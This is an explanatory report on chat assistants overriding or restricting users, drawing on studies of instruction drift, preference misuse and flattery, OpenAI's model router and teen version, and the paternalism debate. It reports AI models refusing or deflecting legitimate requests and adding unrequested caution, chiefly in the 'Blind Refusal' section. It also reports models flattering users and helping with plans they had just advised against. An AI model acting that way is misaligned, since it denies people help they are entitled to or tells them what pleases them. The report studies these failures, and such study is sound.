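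*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using requests taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." When the user made a single request at the start, accuracy in following it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the drop was at most 12%. When the user replaced the request with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. The age of the request therefore seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. Most of the models were open models well below the frontier, so these figures probably overstate the problem for the best assistants.

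When given a list of saved preferences, the newest models tend to make the opposite mistake and apply a preference where it doesn't belong. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a list of 16 memories about a user. Each test paired a situation where a particular preference should guide the answer with one where it shouldn't. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and handled both correctly in only 4% to 18%. These figures exclude replies that hedged by offering both options.

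In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. When it had to choose between ready-made replies, it picked the one that suggested the affordable coffee. Overall, the models did much better at choosing a suitable reply than at writing one.

Here too, a trained habit of using memories can override what the user has just said about the situation. This doesn't show that the same models would do well on PrefEval, because a preference in a short list is much easier to notice than a remark from 300 turns earlier.

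### Forgetting or override?

An assistant that returns to bullet points 20 turns after a user asked for none may have lost the request, or its trained habit may have overridden a request it could still use. An early study of this drift, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), favoured the first kind of explanation. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), that study attributed drift to the original instruction losing influence as the conversation grows.

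An experiment that compares requests agreeing with the habit to requests opposing it, the same number of turns after each request, can show a gap caused by forgetting alone. An assistant that has forgotten a request falls back on its habit, which satisfies the agreeing request by accident. Suppose it normally uses bullet points in 80% of replies, and after 20 turns it has forgotten half of all requests. Users who asked for bullet points get them 90% of the time (50% + half of 80%), while users who asked for no bullet points get replies without them only 60% of the time (50% + half of 20%), a gap of 30 percentage points.

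The experiment therefore also needs to test recall. The researcher copies each conversation just before the final question and, in the copy, asks the assistant what the user requested. The comparison then includes only conversations in which the assistant answers the recall question correctly.

| Result when the assistant can restate the request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It follows both kinds of request | Earlier failures came from forgetting |
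| It follows agreeing requests but breaks opposing ones | The habit overrides the request |
| It breaks both kinds | It neglects old instructions in general |

Testing some requests immediately, with no turns in between, would identify habits like GPT-4.1's em dashes that need no distance to prevail.

Researchers have tried parts of this design separately. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested recall while seven models revised research proposals that had to respect fixed limits. The models could restate the limits almost perfectly, but in many runs they still stretched or broke at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the rate ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3, and a stricter judge found more violations. This rules out forgetting as the main cause but doesn't show that habit is the cause, because the simulated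 user kept asking for changes such as "Add one more component," and the models may have given the latest request too much weight.

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) came closer to testing habit. They told three models to be cold or sarcastic, ran each through the same 100-turn scripts, and compared every reply with the model's usual reply at the same turn. The table shows the average difference from the usual style on 7-point scales.

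| Model | Cold: early → late turns | Sarcastic: early → late turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7 → 2.0 | 2.8 → 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.6 → 2.1 | 2.8 → 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 → 2.5 | 3.8 → 3.7 |

Gemini kept up the sarcasm almost perfectly but became warmer when told to be cold. If it had only been forgetting old instructions, both styles should have faded about equally. However, the study measured the two styles on different scales and included no request that matched a model's habits.

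Other tests deliberately leave out requests that match what models already do. Canaverde and colleagues removed any request that models usually satisfy unprompted, and PrefEval includes only questions where the generic answer is wrong. Assuming how models would handle the omitted requests would be risky. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) pushed models both towards and away from their initial leanings on moral dilemmas, and some were easier to push away from them than towards them, even when the leaning was strong.

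### Tastes that the average hides

According to Freeburg, Altman has acknowledged that OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's em dashes to suit users' preferences. Such a change can please most people and annoy the rest every time they use the product. Few people are in the majority on everything. If 70% of users prefer long replies, 70% prefer bullet points and 70% prefer a warm tone, and these tastes are unrelated, only 34% want all three. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the result "preference mediocrity" and argues that a single reward model for everyone is suboptimal for nearly everyone.

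To study such differences, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings to detailed profiles of 1,500 people, and it concentrates on subjects where people disagree. Kirk and colleagues used it to compare four versions of an assistant, with these results:

| Version | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
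|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings and tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings only | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic, with a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on ratings from a varied group brought most of the benefit, and tuning to the individual added an average of only 1.5 points. This counts against the strongest claims about mediocrity, at least for this model. But that average could mean that everyone gained slightly, or that one person in ten gained 15 points and the rest nothing. The second case would matter a great deal to people with unusual tastes. PRISM was also poorly suited to learning who wants short answers, because the original models were told to keep every reply under 50 words.

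### Remedies, and the risk of flattery

The easiest remedy is to repeat the request. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often when they also had a demanding task to do. Labelling the instruction clearly and repeating it at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100% in many cases. An assistant's software could do this automatically with saved instructions. Those instructions may stay accurate for a long time, since 92% of returning PRISM participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still held.

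Saved instructions cover only what people think to write down. Memory collects preferences from past conversations, but the assistant must then judge when each one applies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes training that judgement on people's ratings of how replies use the assistant's memories.

The method that Kirk and colleagues used goes further by tuning to the individual. Each user has a short series of learned numbers, which the system places before the prompt, where they act like ten extra words. Training adjusts these numbers and the model together to make replies the user rated highly more likely. New users get a generic series. People seem comfortable with the principle, because participants rated methods based on their own statements and ratings at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, against 52.5 for methods that infer their preferences from things like chat history.

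However, a system that learns from someone's ratings also learns how much that person enjoys agreement. In the PRISM-X experiment, each extra point of flattery on a 10-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. Training on pooled ratings had already made the model more flattering, so personalisation isn't the only cause. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was a change to the assistant's general personality. Altman promised to fix it after complaints (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*).

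Personal tuning could reduce flattery for a writer who wants harsh criticism, provided the writer actually rates harsh replies highly, but it would increase flattery for someone who rewards praise. A developer could let each person's ratings adjust length and format while holding accuracy and candour to a common standard. It is harder to decide whether ratings should adjust tone, because someone who asks for a gentler tone may also want a kinder verdict.

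## Chat assistants that restrict or redirect a user's choice

OpenAI was trying to remove ChatGPT's habit of using em dashes, but in other cases it has deliberately given people something other than what they chose. The best-documented example is GPT-4o, an older model that many users loved for its warm, agreeable style.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, explains that a "router" now chose which version of GPT-5 handled each request, and that some versions were cheaper and weaker than others. Altman defended the change by calling the old menu a "very confusing mess".

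According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users complained of broken workflows, while others felt they had lost a companion. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman said the model would return, admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake, and promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o came back only for paying subscribers.

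OpenAI's removal of the model is a borderline override. People's earlier menu choices were good evidence of what they wanted, and OpenAI quickly reversed the removal, which shows that it could realistically have kept the model. But a model costs money to run, so whether to keep offering it isn't purely the user's business. A company has less excuse when it offers a model on its menu and then answers with a different one.

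### Messages moved to another model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI gave the example of a conversation with signs of acute distress, and said it was making the change because reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

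Later that month, subscribers noticed that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces in full. The system applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. It worked message by message, so the chosen model could answer one and a different model the next. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

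The technology news site The Decoder reported that users got no notice of a switch, despite Altman's promise in August. It also described one user's technical review, which found that the system often switched models for harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that nobody could turn the switching off. One subscriber called the menu "basically UI theater".

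The complaints continued when OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1. By then, The Decoder reports, at least some replies carried a label such as "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". Users said that venting about work or describing a fight in Dungeons & Dragons could trigger a switch, and they asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn switching off. Some neurodivergent users, who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, said the extra caution had made it harder to use. The session drew more than 1,200 comments, but The Decoder notes that the forum attracts enthusiasts, while OpenAI designed the system for a broader public that rarely uses the menu.

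Even an accurate detector would make many needless switches, because few messages come from people in crisis. Suppose 1,000 messages in a million do, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would make 900 justified switches and 9,990 needless ones, so about 11 out of every 12 switches would affect someone who was not in crisis.

These switches, including those that help someone in danger, meet all three conditions for an override. The user had explicitly selected a model, another one answered, and OpenAI could have limited the system to cases of acute distress or let users turn it off.

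### Deaths, lawsuits and a promise to relax

OpenAI had serious reasons for caution. In spring 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and affirm their destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. The Decoder mentions reports that GPT-4o may have contributed to suicides. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths. People in crisis may be strongly attached to a model that agrees with everything, and they are also the users its agreement can hurt most.

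In October 2025 Altman wrote that restrictions meant for people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems, as eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026) recounts. He promised to relax most of the restrictions and to let verified adults have erotic conversations. OpenAI shelved the erotic version indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's own explanation is that it first wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

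### GPT-4o's last 0.1%

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had shaped the newer models, which let people pick a "Friendly" style and adjust the warmth of replies. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were rebelling, partly because they found the replacement cold.

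The figure of 0.1% understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying subscribers, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Platformer put ChatGPT's total at 700 million users a week in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people who had picked an old model over a newer default.

A company can reasonably stop maintaining a product that few people use because of the cost, but low use doesn't show that the replacement suited those people.

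### What users can choose now

OpenAI now releases and retires ChatGPT models quickly. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. For ordinary chats, the model depends on the user's plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, most paying users get GPT-6 Sol and others get GPT-6 Luna. People can still choose how much reasoning goes into an answer, and those who use ChatGPT for coding or longer work projects can pick from a list of models.

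OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* states that people with business and school accounts can use an older model that is still available only if an administrator enables it, and that existing conversations may move to a newer model once the old one is retired. Individual subscribers sometimes get a transition period. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a subscriber complained that they could not find GPT-5.2 Thinking, although according to a help page it was supposed to remain available for 90 days after its successor's launch.

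The October notes don't mention the safety router, and it is unclear whether the router still works as it did in 2025. OpenAI has also introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes about worrying earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If they work as described, ChatGPT can respond to signs of danger that a single message doesn't show, and should rely less on emotional wording alone.

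### Refusing to help with unjust rules

A refusal overrides the user more completely than a switch of model, because the user gets no help. In its January announcement, OpenAI listed "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses" among the things it still had to fix.

Most tests of unnecessary refusal use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) summarises one such test, OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, the rankings by safety and by unnecessary refusals had a correlation of 0.89, so models that scored as safer also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

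Pattison and colleagues then tested something harder, which is whether a model will help someone break a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. They used four kinds of justification:

- The authority had no right to make the rule.
- The rule itself is unjust or absurd.
- Someone applied a reasonable rule unfairly, for example to events before it existed.
- The rule is fair, but this person has a compelling reason for an exception.

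A language model wrote 1,290 requests, including a control group about fair rules. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and housing associations. Automated checks removed any case in which a politically moderate reader might defend the rule. The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Another model sorted the replies into help, refusal and deflection, which means offering sympathy or alternatives without the help requested. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these judgements and almost always agreed with them.

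The models failed to help in 75.4% of 19,430 replies about rules that didn't deserve obedience. They distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, helping with only 4.2% of requests to get around fair ones. Versions of GPT-5.4 were the strictest, helping with 8% to 11% of the justified requests. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped people get around fair rules 33.5% of the time, so it was mostly more permissive and not much better at telling the two apart. The judging model classified more than half of the unhelpful replies as discussing whether the rule deserved obedience, although the human reviewers thought it did so too often.

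The 75.4% includes deflections, so a reply that explained how to appeal an unfair decision counts the same as an outright refusal. Many of the requests called for information that someone else could use to cause harm. On the other requests, the models still withheld help 59.6% of the time. The study also treats each user's story as true, but a real assistant hears only the user's side. A tenant who is breaking a fair rule may describe it as an outrage, so some caution is reasonable.

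Only some of these refusals are overrides, because many rules protect other people. The clearest overrides involve rules that protect nobody's legitimate interests, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families.

These figures are for models from early 2026, which the researchers accessed without ChatGPT's own settings. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-6. More recent evidence is anecdotal. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an August update to Google's Gemini app made it refuse harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown. It also cites a report, posted before that update, that the filters missed explicit images they were meant to stop. A filter that makes both mistakes needs to distinguish harmful from harmless content more accurately, because loosening or tightening it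 would reduce one mistake but increase the other.

### Helping with what the reply advises against

An assistant can also go along with a request it should have resisted. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) uses a script in which a 30-year-old says the day felt like dying, adds that people treat them as past their prime, and then asks for something that might win respect. The request is for a luxury item in one version, a famous partner in another, and weight loss through appetite suppressants and perhaps cosmetic surgery in the third. Lee ran each version 100 times on each of three models and recorded two things about the final reply.

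| Model | Told the user this wouldn't solve the underlying problem | Helped the user pursue it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

Lee uses the term *adaptive capitulation* for replies in which an assistant agrees that the world is unfair to the user, then treats this as a reason to help with a purchase the assistant has just called pointless. Grok, for instance, told a user that a bag wouldn't make them impressive, then listed its "Top Picks to Level Up".

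The 900 sessions provide less evidence than 900 independent ones would, because Lee set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. In effect, Lee tested three scripts and three models. No real person took part, so nobody knows whether the help would have harmed anyone. It is also debatable whether giving the help was wrong. An adult who has had a bad day is still entitled to buy a handbag, and Lee accepts that Claude's approach has a drawback, since withholding all practical information treats the user's goal as illegitimate. The case for holding back is much stronger when someone in distress asks about drugs and surgery. Lee suggests that an assistant could give the help along with one brief, gentle reminder of other sources of self-worth, but hasn't tested the idea.

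The two studies show that one model can make both mistakes. GPT-5.4 was the strictest model family in the test of unjust rules, yet it helped Lee's distressed character 91% of the time. Its caution seems to depend more on whether a request involves breaking a rule than on the state of the person asking. Relaxing all its refusals would help people facing unjust rules but not Lee's character. Some people in the real conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed followed an assistant's advice and regretted it.

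### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI is more willing to restrict users it believes are under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a version for 13- to 17-year-olds with tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and graphic content. The chatbot should avoid romantic language and never imply that it has feelings. When a student seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, it steers them towards a study mode that works through the problem step by step, even though the student may want only the answer.

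Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary, wants to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them or exposing them to unsuitable material. The year before, researchers from a watchdog group had posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds, and ChatGPT typically warned them about risky behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalised plans for it.

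Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of media, found that many of the new protections didn't work. Its researchers ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the group published in October 2026, rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The teen version reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary. It also fell short of their 95% standard on three of five severe harms.

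Alerts to parents also worked badly. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute infers that the system gives more weight to accumulated history than to the seriousness of a teenager's latest message. If so, it resembles the music app with a strong prior, even though one serious message should be enough to trigger an alert.

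The Institute gets some of its money from AI companies, including ones whose products it tests, though it says the companies have no influence over its results. The Institute set the 95% standard itself.

### When the age estimate is wrong

ChatGPT gives the teen version to anyone who reports an age between 13 and 17 or whose age its software estimates as under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate draws on signals such as the subjects someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. The estimate can override the date of birth given at sign-up and can move an adult into the teen version after months of ordinary use.

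A stated birth date is good evidence for most people, but weak evidence for separating adults from teenagers who gave a false one. The larger issue is how the system acts on doubt. When it introduced the plan, OpenAI wrote that if it was not confident about someone's age, it would "take the safer route" and treat them as under 18. Suppose it considers missing a teenager nine times as bad as restricting an adult. If *p* is the probability that the user is under 18, leaving the account alone has an expected cost of 9*p*, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Restricting is the cheaper mistake whenever

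9*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 10%

At that threshold, an adult whom the system rates as 85% likely to be an adult still gets the teen version. The system correctly judges that the user is probably an adult, but the outcome depends on how heavily the designer weighted each kind of mistake, much as a small penalty kept betting videos in Martin's feed. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults, wrongly restricting 1% of those adults would affect nine million people.

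An adult in this position can correct the mistake by giving the company Persona a live selfie, an identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many people are bothered by having to hand over more personal information to disprove the software's guess. One subscriber, quoted by PiunikaWeb (2025), asked why paying by credit card didn't count as proof. However, a teenager could be using a parent's card.

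OpenAI promised in January 2026 that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. According to its help page as of November, adults whom a new estimate has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time, but others must check whether their account offers the option. Not every account does, and adults without it have no quick way to correct a mistaken restriction.

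The system also makes the opposite mistake. Common Sense Media's testers registered some accounts as adults and used them for many days, and none moved to the teen version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The system can therefore disregard a person's stated age whether they say they are an adult or a minor.

### Whom each limit protects

The teen version restricts teenagers for their own good, but an adult placed in it by mistake is restricted to protect teenagers who claimed to be older. That adult is much like a traveller searched at an airport, who puts up with a small inconvenience for other people's safety.

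| Limit | Benefit to the user | Benefit to other people | Benefit to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving distressed messages to a reasoning model | More careful replies in a crisis | Little | Less risk of lawsuits |
| Moving possibly illegal requests to another model | Little | Fewer victims of crime | Less risk of lawsuits |
| Choosing a version of GPT-5 automatically | No confusing menu | None | Lower computing costs |
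| Retiring GPT-4o | Less exposure to flattery | None | Fewer models to maintain |
| Teen version, for a teenager | Less harmful content | Reassurance for parents | Less risk of lawsuits |
| Teen version, for a misjudged adult | None | Safer access for teenagers | Less risk of lawsuits |

OpenAI gains something from every one of these limits, so the details of a design can be better evidence of its motives than the gain itself. Platformer suspected that companies would push users towards the cheapest model, and GPT-5's ordinary router could do that. For distressed users, OpenAI planned to send messages to slower reasoning models, which normally cost more. But the "5.1 thinking mini" label suggests a smaller model, so saving money may have influenced the details. OpenAI also shows no advertisements in teen accounts, so it may lose some revenue each time it mistakes an adult for a teenager,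 though a lawsuit could cost it far more.

A wish to protect users does not easily explain why OpenAI didn't tell them about switches in September 2025. A short label would not have changed the careful reply, and OpenAI later used one.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, makes the opposite complaint to the subscribers'. He argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features, such as suggesting that the chatbot has feelings for the user, and that it leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The first claim is plausible, at least where the restrictions work. The launch alone doesn't establish the second, because something unsuitable for a 13-year-old may be harmless or welcome to an adult. OpenAI could find out how many adults want the stricter rules by offering them as an option.

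## When overriding a user is paternalism, and whether it is justified

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice for their own good, without their consent. OpenAI, for example, presents the limits in ChatGPT's teen version as good for the teenagers themselves. Philosophers have argued for centuries about when paternalism is justified, but mostly with governments in mind, and only some of their arguments apply to companies. Many overrides aren't paternalism, because the designer had another reason or never foresaw the conflict.

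### What makes an override paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy, meaning their control over their own life;
2. the other person has not consented;
3. the only reason for the act is a belief that it will benefit the other person or protect them from harm.

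The second condition can be met even if the user doesn't protest. Someone who never learns of an interference hasn't consented to it, so a hidden rule in a feed can be as paternalistic as an open refusal.

| Case | Interferes with a choice? | Without consent? | For the user's own good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed brings back the betting videos Martin rejected, because they earn money | Yes | Yes | No |
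| A robot pulls Amira's hand controls towards the mug because its list omits the napkin | Yes | Yes | No, nobody intended it |
| A robot limits Amira's speed so that she won't spill her tea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An app enforces a limit that Martin asked for last week | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT gives an adult the teen version by mistake | Yes | Yes | No, for the good of teenagers |

Only the speed limit meets all three conditions. A feed ranked for revenue may wrong its users more seriously than a paternalist would, but its designer can't defend it as good for them. The case of the misjudged adult is close to what Dworkin calls *impure* paternalism, which restricts people besides those it protects. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers.

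The robot with the incomplete list fails the third condition because its designers formed no view about whether Amira would be better off with a mug. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell argues that paternalism doesn't require an intention to make someone better off. In his example, a park ranger bans climbing on some rocks solely to protect lichens, but because the rocks have seen several accidents, a climber could reasonably call the ban paternalistic. Cornell thinks an act is paternalistic if it expresses the idea that people can't judge for themselves. A missing napkin suggests little more than an oversight. But a robot that takes over the steering could express that idea whatever its designers intended, as it seems to have done for the participant in Javdani's feeding study who felt inadequate.

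The word "only" in the third condition is also a problem, as Dworkin recognises. Read strictly, it would exempt almost every company from the charge of paternalism, since a limit that protects users usually also protects the company from lawsuits. Asking what justification the company offers is more useful. If the company appeals to the user's own good, that claim has to be sound, whatever else the company gains.

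### Soft, hard and libertarian paternalism

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended *soft paternalism*, the view that others may interfere with a person's action only when it isn't voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody present speaks his language well enough to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, even if he means to die. A *hard paternalist* thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

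Whether overriding a user is justified depends largely on how voluntary an action must be to rule out interference. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the soft view as allowing interference only with actions that a person did not choose in a "substantially voluntary" way. By that standard, a designer probably couldn't justify stopping someone from playing one more video at 1 a.m., because being tired doesn't make the choice involuntary. A stricter standard would let the designer intervene whenever a person hasn't thought clearly, which happens to everyone daily.

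Another distinction is whether a paternalist interferes only with people's means or also with their ends. A *weak* paternalist interferes only when people choose a poor way of getting what they want, for example by making them wear seat belts if they prefer safety to convenience. A *strong* paternalist also interferes when people's aims seem mistaken, as with a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safer. An assistant that urges a student to attempt a problem first serves her aim if she wants to master the subject, but if she only wants to pass, its designer is replacing her aim with one the designer considers better.

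The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed *libertarian paternalism*, which means steering people towards better choices while leaving every option open. Their tool is the nudge, and the best-known example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. By their definition, a nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid".

### The argument for overriding

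The case for overriding people for their own good has four premises:

1. People make predictable mistakes.
2. The designer can tell what would be better for them.
3. The intervention brings it about.
4. The gain outweighs the loss of autonomy.

Conly's *Against Autonomy* defends an ambitious version of this argument. She wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions and require people to save more. In his review for The New York Review of Books, Sunstein lists her four tests for such a law. It must prevent something that conflicts with people's own long-term aims, it must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and it must do better than the alternatives. The first test covers the first two premises, the second test covers the third premise, and the last two tests cover the fourth.

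### Do people make predictable mistakes?

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people make choices that don't serve their own interests. Sunstein cites research on present bias, the habit of putting today's comfort ahead of much larger benefits later, and a study in which over 80% of drivers thought they were safer and more skilful than the median driver. Conly notes that about a fifth of American adults smoked when she was writing, although most of them probably wished they didn't. Decades of public education had not solved the problem, because people can know a fact without grasping what it means for them.

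Some of this evidence shows only that people are inconsistent. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Those who had been given the mug and could sell it back typically valued it at $7.12, while those choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The results don't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low, even though the difference looks irrational.

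In one experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of choosing shouldn't matter, but the inconsistency doesn't show that the healthy snack was the right choice. Similarly, if a company finds that its users watch trashier videos at midnight than at noon, it needs some evidence of which choice serves them better before it can call the pattern a mistake.

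### Can the designer tell what would be better?

Thaler and Sunstein define the better choice as the one people would make with complete information, full attention, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. This is a demanding form of considered preference. Infante and colleagues object that Thaler and Sunstein imagine an "inner rational agent" in each of us, who already knows what we want but can't act on it because of our faulty psychology.

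Infante and colleagues test the idea on Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. The manager wants to give prominence to whichever Joe would choose without his human failings. They therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he cannot calculate how to weigh health against pleasure, and he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he makes no error by following that feeling. His choice can therefore depend on the display, like Joe's, so the manager has no hidden preference to discover.

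The objection is strong where people have no settled view, for example on whether 30 or 40 minutes of video a night would be better for them. It is weaker where an independent standard exists. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who chooses a more expensive tariff for the same electricity has made a mistake. They also accept that a model with two conflicting systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Martin is closer to that drug user than to Joe, because he set the standard himself when he asked for fewer betting videos.

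Conly's best reply is to accept people's own aims and correct only the means. If a friend were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, she would grab his arm even if he refused to believe her warning, because she is confident that he wants a drink that won't kill him. Prescription rules rest on similar reasoning, since most patients can't assess a drug however much they read about it. Outsiders may also know the odds better than the person taking the risk. For example, a video company with records of millions of accounts could learn that people who turn on a certain feature tend to regret it within a month.

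But those records give the company information about people in general. Mill warned that even a sound general rule is likely to fit some individuals badly, and Sunstein makes the same objection to Conly. Someone who keeps putting off a diet may lack willpower, or may care more about good meals than about losing weight. In his review of Conly's *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin lists people who put something else ahead of their health, including cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile, athletes who take dangerous drugs to perform better, and doctors who risk their lives to prove a hypothesis. An outsider who assumed they all valued health most would try to correct choices that were not mistakes.

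### Does the intervention work?

Conly prefers bans to nudges partly because bans are more effective, since a nudged smoker can still smoke. She also thinks nudges are manipulative because they exploit people's biases instead of reasoning with them, so they give us "the worst of both worlds". Her favourite example of a successful ban is New York's on trans fats, which she believes brought large health benefits with few drawbacks.

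Software designers can enforce a rule far more easily than a city can, but enforcing it doesn't guarantee that users benefit. A person whose assistant won't discuss appetite suppressants may find a worse source. An intervention can also change nothing, like the TikTok break videos that nearly everyone skipped.

The designer's interests make both failures more likely. A company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to prefer reminders that people ignore to ones that work, and TikTok's 5% guardrail shows how such a preference can become a rule. A company worried about lawsuits has the opposite incentive, to refuse too much, because it gets blamed for a harmful reply but rarely for an unhelpful one. Conly's argument offers companies little support. She defends laws passed by a democratically elected government, and users can't vote a designer out, though they can sometimes leave. She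 also says that weaknesses everyone shares can't justify giving one group power over others.

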